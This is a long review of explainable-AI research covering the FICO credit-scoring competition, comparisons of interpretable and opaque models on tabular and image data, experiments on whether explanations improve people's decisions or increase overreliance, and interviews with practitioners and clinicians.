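The credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 that allows a fairly direct test. It gave researchers about 10,000 applications from homeowners for credit secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each applicant. The researchers had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, as about half had done. According to *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, which Rudin co-wrote, the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked.

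Rudin's team, led from Duke University, built an interpretable model instead. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explained why in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*: all 23 inputs were already meaningful, and most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data.

Their model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. For each group, it gives the applicant points and converts them into a risk of default based on that group alone. It then combines the ten risks into one. The team also let certain inputs push the risk in only one direction, so a longer credit history, for example, never counts against an applicant.

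Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared this model with many others on FICO's data. One was XGBoost, a popular program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The team tested most models on both the original numbers and yes-or-no inputs, such as whether an applicant's accounts were on average less than 48 months old. AUC, in the last column, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

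| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's interpretable model | yes-or-no | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | yes-or-no | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | yes-or-no | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Neural network, two layers | yes-or-no | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | yes-or-no | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| XGBoost | original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Neural network, two layers | original | 68.4% | 0.750 |
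| IBM's rule-learning method | | 71.1% | 0.621 |

Duke's lead of 0.6 points over XGBoost means little, because each model's accuracy typically varied by about 2 points from one test to another. But the opaque models were no more accurate than Duke's. Preparing the inputs made more difference than the choice of algorithm, raising XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and the neural network's by 4.7. This supports Rudin's argument about working on the data. However, the comparison comes from the team that built Duke's model, and specialists in neural networks might have made theirs more accurate.

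Duke received a special award, but IBM won the competition. FICO gave IBM's team the highest score, based on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction and how long the explanations took to go through.

IBM's method, which Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) describe in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, is interpretable too. It learns sets of rules such as "high risk if the applicant has fewer than five accounts, or has at least seven accounts and more than $1,000 of debt". The user limits the set's complexity, which is the number of rules plus the number of conditions. This example has two rules and three conditions, so its complexity is five. The program then looks for the most accurate set within the limit.

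When the Duke team ran this method on the loan data, it was 2.7 points less accurate than Duke's model and much worse at ranking applicants. So the competition produced some evidence of a trade-off, but both models were interpretable, and the one that produced the winning explanations was less accurate.

The Duke team was not sure it had served FICO's needs as well as its customers'. Chen and colleagues wrote that companies usually don't want a model that everyone can read, since they may prefer to keep a "secret sauce". A company may therefore keep an opaque model that is no more accurate than a readable one.

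### Other tables of data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested a wider range of problems. They compared seven generalised additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tables of data, in 68,500 runs. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can see how much an income of $40,000 adds to or subtracts from the score. The study found "no strict trade-off" on tabular data.

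More recent comparisons have mostly found the same. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, is competitive with XGBoost and random forests on standard tests, including one that uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), an interpretable version of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, did about as well as its opaque counterpart. The interpretable network in *XNNTab* (2025) beat other interpretable models on nearly every dataset, though on one dataset it was slightly less accurate than XGBoost and random forests.

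Some of these comparisons come from people introducing a new interpretable model, who want it to do well. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn of this bias in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They had no model of their own to promote when they tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They included no opaque models, so they could not measure the gap in accuracy, but their results matter for anyone who tries to. The explainable boosting machine was among the best methods for predicting a number, such as a price, while no method was reliably best for yes-or-no problems. A company that finds one decision tree worse than XGBoost has therefore learned little about interpretable models in general.

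Opaque models are sometimes more accurate on tabular data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and lists of rules, though the loss of accuracy from using the interpretable models was limited.

The gap can be larger when the answer depends on many inputs in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data. One extra chart would solve the problem for a single pair of interacting inputs, such as the refused loan applicant's income and debt. But 20 inputs form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five, which is too many charts for anyone to read. PwC gives genetics as a field where predictions depend almost entirely on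 combinations.

DARPA's chart also puts deep learning at the most accurate end, which is wrong for data in tables. *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks* reports research by Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux, who found that neural networks do worse on such data than decision trees and models built from them. The most accurate models for tables are typically combinations of many trees, which are still opaque.

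### When people can't read the readable model

Nearly all these studies measure accuracy but assume how explainable a model is from its type. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't compare interpretability objectively across different types of model. Their 16 methods include k-nearest neighbours, which predicts that a new case will turn out like the most similar past cases. The procedure is easy to describe, but a loan officer could not compare a new applicant with 10,000 past ones in her head.

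Even short rules vary in how hard they are to follow. The CORELS model is a list in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones did not, so a reader has to remember what she has already ruled out. Dash and colleagues cite a user study that measured this extra effort, and chose rules that people can read in any order.

Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once, but the Duke model has 23 inputs, most with several thresholds. The team also gave users shorter summaries. According to one, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 past applicants with a poor external credit rating and high use of their available credit. The summary is true of every applicant it covers, which LIME's explanations aren't guaranteed to be, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its predictions. So even a fully interpretable model may need a separate explanation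 for a busy loan officer.

In 2022, Bell and colleagues measured explainability with people, using real public policy problems. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that they found no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy, but also that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. The first finding counts against DARPA's chart, and the second counts against the assumption that people will understand a simpler model put in place of a black box. Separate experiments are needed to test whether simpler models lead to better decisions.

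### Images and language

A photograph is a table too, with a brightness value for every pixel, but a single pixel means nothing on its own. If a dog moves slightly to the left, most of the values change, but the picture still shows a dog. An additive model with a curve for each pixel would be useless, because the same pixel is part of an ear in one picture and part of the sky in the next. The Duke team could rely on simple curves because FICO's data already came in meaningful terms, such as "months since the last late payment". With photographs, the model has to learn which patterns matter, and deep networks are far better at this than any model a person can read in full.

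The same is true of language. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a novel or answer questions about a contract. According to DARPA's solicitation, older systems that reasoned with readable symbols were too expensive to build and failed to handle the complexity of the real world. For this kind of data, the tension DARPA described between accuracy and explainability is real and large.

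Rudin disagrees, at least about images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, describes several methods that make deep vision networks more interpretable without making them less accurate, even on the hardest benchmarks. But "interpretable" means something weaker here than it does for three rules about age and previous offences. A network might, for example, label a bird a woodpecker because its head resembles the heads of particular woodpeckers in the training data. A person can check that comparison, which is more than a heat map offers, but can't follow how the network judged the heads to be alike.

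Another option is to have a network find named features, as Raytheon BBN's team did with wheels and handlebars, and then apply a short list of rules to those features to reach a conclusion. Such a system will lose accuracy if a relevant feature is not among those named.

### Finding out the price

For most tables with meaningful columns, a company has no good reason to assume that an interpretable model will be noticeably less accurate. It should expect a noticeable loss of accuracy if the answer depends on complicated combinations of inputs, if the model has to fit on an index card, or if the data are images, sound or text.

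A more explainable model may also take more effort to build. Rudin acknowledges that good interpretable models need more computing and expert knowledge, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". A few more days of work are well worth it for a model that decides who gets a mortgage, but may not be for one that recommends a shop's products.

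*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and moving to a complex one only if the gain is significant and relevant. It cites earlier work in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the use. For a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year, one more percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more correct decisions. That gain could easily justify an opaque model, unless staff who can understand the simpler one would catch more than 1,000 of its mistakes.

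Rudin proposed that organisations introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. A lender, for example, would have to build at least one interpretable model and publish the difference in accuracy between it and the black box.

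## Controlled experiments: do explanations improve people's decisions?

Loan officers will not necessarily make better decisions if their lender replaces its black box with an equally accurate interpretable model, or keeps the black box and adds SHAP scores. Researchers can test whether explanations help by showing them to some people and not to others, then comparing their decisions. Experiments of this kind outside DARPA's programme have covered tasks from pricing flats to reading X-rays. Explanations sometimes helped, but more often they made no measurable difference, and in some experiments they led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

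### What to compare with what

The most informative experiments compare people working alone, people with an AI's advice, and people with both advice and an explanation, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under all three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 points of the six-point gain, and the other 0.8 could easily be chance.

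When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, an explanation can raise their scores just by making them accept its answers more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight earlier studies of explanations and found that in every one the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it was advising. In one study, people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones by themselves (51.1% right). They reached 74.6% with the AI's help, but would have reached 87.0% by accepting all its answers.

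Participants also need to see some incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the study could not detect overreliance.

Average accuracy can hide overreliance even when some of the advice is wrong. If a decision has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one, so

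share of right decisions = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its right advice that people follow, and w is the share of its wrong advice that they follow. Here is an invented example with an AI that is right in 80 cases out of 100:

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
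| Right decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 8 = 80 |

The explanations add eight right decisions overall, although people now follow 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of eight. The gain disappears if the AI's accuracy falls below about 57%. If the data changed and the AI got only half of the cases right, people who followed its right and wrong advice as often as before would make 67.5% of decisions correctly without explanations and 65% with them.

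### A price formula that people could read

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models assumes that people will make good use of a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The researchers chose flats so that, for all but one, both versions gave the same rounded prediction and only the presentation differed.

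In the first experiment, each participant with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the predictions, but they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input version as a black box. The model was more accurate than its users on ordinary flats, so following it would have improved their estimates.

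The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the $350,000 stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with the black box did, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and got the same result.

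The last two experiments suggest that this was probably because the formula drew people's attention away from the flat. In the third, participants priced every flat before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared when participants saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the worst estimates of ordinary prices.

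This is evidence against expecting a loan officer to catch errors just because she can read the model. It is weaker evidence about developers. The hospital researchers who found the asthma rule were examining the model itself, with medical knowledge and plenty of time, whereas these participants were lay people pricing one flat after another.

### Good advice and bad advice

Bansal's team tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either could alone. They chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well, so that blindly following the AI would bring little benefit. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text from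 the review or a short argument for an answer to the law question.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the other two tasks showed no significant gain from them either. Highlights chosen by a person did not do significantly better than LIME's.

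The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw a few obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less.

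In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for another three. Half of the clinicians also got heat maps of the X-rays.

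| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have warned the clinicians. Yet clinicians who saw the maps were only 2.3 points more accurate with the biased models than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the biased advice, which reduced accuracy by 11.3 points.

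### Heat maps that pointed to the fault

The best evidence for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked pictures of 200 circuit boards for defects such as missing components. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, and about half also saw a heat map.

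Of the images, 14% had a defect or lesion, so someone who passed every image would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of images with a defect or lesion that people caught and the share of normal images that they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
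|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI scores followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI scores followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers improved on every measure. They followed more good advice and less bad advice, and took no longer to decide, at about five seconds a picture. With heat maps, 73.1% of them did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

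The radiologists' results look more like the invented example. Their accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms, but they also followed more of the AI's wrong scores. This second increase is uncertain. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays and five of the 200 circuit boards, so these percentages are based on very few images.

The heat maps probably worked so well in the factory because they were easy to check. Each one marked where a board seemed to differ from a sound one, and the worker could compare that spot with a picture of a sound board to see whether a component was missing. Such a map is useful for showing the worker where to look, even if it doesn't explain how the AI reached its score. Jabbour's maps, by contrast, directed clinicians to the patient's bones, which are no help in diagnosing pneumonia.

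Senoner and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their experiments cannot show how much the AI's scores alone improved or worsened people's decisions.

### Pooling the results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put results from different tasks on one scale, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

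Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result, and neither did showing its confidence. They concluded that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and machines.

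The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments with the same interface, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a good explanation may do little for a user who lacks the knowledge to assess it.

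A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, which contained 1,955 measured effects. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

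The explanations may not have caused the larger gain. The analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI, more skilled participants or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The measure also rewards overreliance when the AI is better than the person. Citing the 2024 result as if nothing had changed would be wrong, but better evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to see an explanation or not.

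### Why people follow bad advice

People seem to treat an explanation partly as a sign that the AI is competent. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that users rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

Many explanations would not reveal a mistake even to someone who studied them. In an example from Bansal's experiment, the AI wrongly judged a book review to be positive, and the review's most positive sentence was highlighted. That sentence was positive, but the review's negative ending showed that the AI was wrong, and a participant who stopped reading at the highlighted sentence could miss it. The team also tried highlighting evidence for both answers, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with the AI blindly,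 but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If an AI answers a question about a passage and its explanation takes as long to read as the passage, using the explanation saves no work, so people will either do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked. On this view, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

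In one experiment, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer, and some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, people followed wrong suggestions about as often with the route as without it. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the route reduced this overreliance. Solving a maze that size by eye is slow, but checking whether a route crosses any walls is fairly quick. The researchers had expected the route to help in medium mazes too, so their theory predicted the direction of the effect better than the maze size at which it would appear.

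Their other experiments also fit the theory. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A coloured line was easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right", and easier still if it changed colour after crossing a wall. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

This is a good reply to the claim that explanations cannot reduce overreliance, but a route through a maze is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. Any route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall must be right, however the AI found it. A feature attribution does not allow this kind of check. A loan officer who reads that debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.075 cannot tell from that whether the applicant will repay. The theory therefore supports explanations that let people verify the answer, such as the factory's heat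 maps, more than it supports LIME or SHAP.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca's team asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

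The delays and extra steps reduced overreliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% in the other designs. But on the measure that also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

Participants still did worse with bad advice than with none. On the questions the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to think first and 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately.

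Across all questions, the two groups with AI were about equally accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such designs also make people less likely to follow good advice. These designs are therefore most attractive where the AI's mistakes do much more harm than its successes do good.

Buçinca and colleagues say there was a trade-off, because people handled bad advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less. The evidence for this is mixed. Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 with immediate suggestions and 3.72 with the slower designs, and neither this difference nor the one in preference was statistically significant. But people did find the slower designs more complex, and individuals who trusted the AI more were worse at handling its mistakes.

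The thinking-first designs also helped some people more than others. Those who said they enjoyed mental effort benefited more on average.

All the participants who got advice also got an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations contributed anything. Thinking first might have worked just as well with advice without explanations. It had also helped in the third house-price experiment and in the review procedure that Oregon State University tested for DARPA, both of which made people commit to a judgement before they saw the machine's output.

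### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than a list of scores. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and each of the other three got a different kind of output from GPT-4, an old model by 2026.

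| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

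Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. However, GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. That one case is a difference of five percentage points, so much of the radiologists' advantage could come from better answers rather than better explanations.

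Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison left out the cases where the format had made the most difference, so it remains unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps independently of GPT-4's correctness.

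In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed about 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses after reading its reasoning, and about as many when they had little or no explanation. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct errors. Whether the explanation was medically correct also seemed to make little difference to how often they followed the diagnosis.

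The list of five diagnoses had the worst result, with doctors following most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of it. A list with reasons might have been expected to make them more careful, because doctors often consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 made more mistakes in this format and some may have been harder to spot. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but doctors would still have to catch the ones that remained.

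The researchers tested whether GPT-4's explanations were medically correct, not whether they were faithful. An explanation can be correct without describing how the model reached its answer. GPT-4 never gave a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis, but this would be expected whether the reasoning shaped the diagnosis or the model reached a diagnosis early and then wrote an argument for it.

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful would be to add a misleading hint to the case, such as a note that a colleague suspects a tumour. If the model then changed its diagnosis to a tumour but its explanation mentioned only the scan, the explanation would have left out something that influenced the answer. An explanation that mentioned the note would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the rest was faithful.

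Faithfulness may matter less to the radiologist than to a regulator. If GPT-4 writes that a mass contains fat, she can check this on the scan, even if the claim played no part in how the model reached its answer.

### What most papers measure instead

Most papers on explainable AI report no experiments with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. Only 253 used a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people.

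The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search missed papers that described their experiments in different terms. Bansal's abstract, for instance, mentions "user studies", which was not a search term. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that about one in five papers had involved users. They point out that even if their own figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people.

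Researchers who do involve people often give them a proxy task, such as guessing what the model will predict. This tests people's understanding of the model and is cheaper than measuring their decisions, but it can mislead researchers about whether an explanation is useful. The two-input price formula would have clearly passed this test, although it did not improve people's own estimates and made them worse at correcting its mistake about bathrooms.

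Users' opinions can mislead in the same way. In Bansal's experiment, people who judged beer reviews with highlights made by a person were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, but more of them found the AI's help useful (70% compared with 57%).

Some of the 128 papers that Suh's team counted used even weaker tests. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one, or only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable.

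## Interviews and trials in workplaces: what users ask for and what they use

Outside experiments, people see explanations only if someone has built them into the software, and companies have mostly done this for their own engineers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so said their organisations used explanations of individual outputs, mostly so that engineers and data scientists could check a model before release.

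Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. They were probably more interested in explanation than the average company.

### Explanations for the people who built the model

Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the uses they heard about. Three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and the other five served engineers. For the first three, the organisations judged explanations by completeness, meaning that the scores in an explanation add up to the model's output. Scores can add up without helping a loan officer recognise a bad loan. None of the eight entries lists better decisions as a criterion.

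The organisations had practical reasons for not showing explanations to more people. Some kinds took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could have exposed private data. The explanations also often contradicted what subject experts believed, partly because the models had picked up correlations with no causal basis. Some organisations therefore had an expert approve each explanation before users saw it. This keeps users from seeing nonsensical explanations, but it can also hide a fault, because an explanation that looks wrong to an expert may accurately describe a bad model.

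One scientist said that senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and in some organisations it became a box to tick.

Later interviews found a similar division. The 14 practitioners from 11 companies interviewed for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* often used SHAP and LIME to understand how models worked, but typically prepared tailored explanations for everyone else. Tailoring seems more useful than giving a manager a SHAP chart, although 14 interviews can't show how many companies do it.

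### What data scientists miss

Even engineers can misread these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used an additive model whose curves they could read directly. The researchers had built in six common problems that other data scientists had described. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model then treated being 38 as a sign of a high income.

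Only four of the 11 participants noticed. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The chart showed the model's behaviour accurately, and the jump was the sort of fault it should have helped the user catch. The tools may still have helped, because there was no comparison group working without one.

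Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than people who saw the correct charts, but they rated it about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants considered it ready.

People who used the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly than people who used SHAP, and they found the work less demanding. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, at least when the reader is a developer.

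In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) asked 12 data science experts and 11 novices to explore Titanic passenger records with SHAP, talking aloud as they worked. The novices tended to follow the charts. The experts began with hypotheses about the data and consulted SHAP selectively, which made them more cautious but also more rigid.

The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the data and model correctly, and the experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this to the novices having studied every chart, but the difference could easily be chance, because there were few participants and their scores varied widely. The "experts" had scored at least 67% on a test of AI knowledge, and the participants' average age was 25, so few can have had long careers. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The study did not repeat Kaur's hidden problems,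 so it can't show whether data scientists have become better at finding them. It does suggest that beginners in 2026 were still at risk of accepting SHAP's charts too readily.

The researchers had to drop their first round of recruits because most knew less than their test scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions.

### What doctors want to know before the first case

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction, including the AI's known strengths and limitations, its point of view, and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, when it helps to know the colleague's standards,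 such as a tendency to call borderline samples cancer.

The design aim can matter more than any single explanation. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 samples contain cancer, and that a hospital can choose between two settings of the same AI:

| | Set to miss very little | Set to raise few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 151 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 49 of 200 (24.5%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

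A heat map could highlight the same cells under either setting, but the pathologist should respond to the alarms quite differently under each. She therefore needs to know the setting before she sees her first case.

Doctors want reasons for individual outputs as well. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research in which clinicians, responding to imagined situations, wanted to know which inputs a model used so they could make sense of its risk scores. In another study, pathologists had controls for refining an AI's search for similar images, and they also used these to test how the search worked and to tell its errors from their own.

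Evidence about radiology is less direct. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM about their products' users. One, who worked on medical imaging software, wanted users to hear that "we know this fails in this way". The designer also said that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted, so every additional explanation had a drawback.

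Another designer, who worked on a tool for treatment decisions, thought doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The team asked how a doctor would look for evidence, then built the tool to find published papers about similar patients and show the relevant statements. A doctor can check each statement against the paper and her own patient.

These requests concern what users should learn when they first use a system. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about this stage for *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, because researchers still knew little about how to introduce AI and its explanations to people without technical training.

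### Birdwatchers who test their app

Kim's team studied a less serious use of AI, the bird-identification app Merlin, which suggests a species from a photograph or a recording. The study's 20 participants used the app regularly and ranged from beginners to professional ornithologists.

In a survey, the app's users were curious about almost everything, including its data, its accuracy and its reasons for a particular answer. When interviewers then asked how much effort the users would make to find out, half said they would not go far out of their way, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Those most eager to find out either worked with AI or were unusually interested in birds.

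When the interviewers asked about using the app, people made more practical requests. Eight wanted it to show its confidence. Others wanted it to mark where in a recording it had detected each species, which would help when several birds were singing at once. These marks would make an answer easier to check, much as the heat maps did for the Siemens factory workers.

Some users had already tested the app's limits without being told to. They played it other animals' calls or their own bird impressions, or removed the location from a recording to see whether the answer changed. This is close to what DARPA's psychologists recommended.

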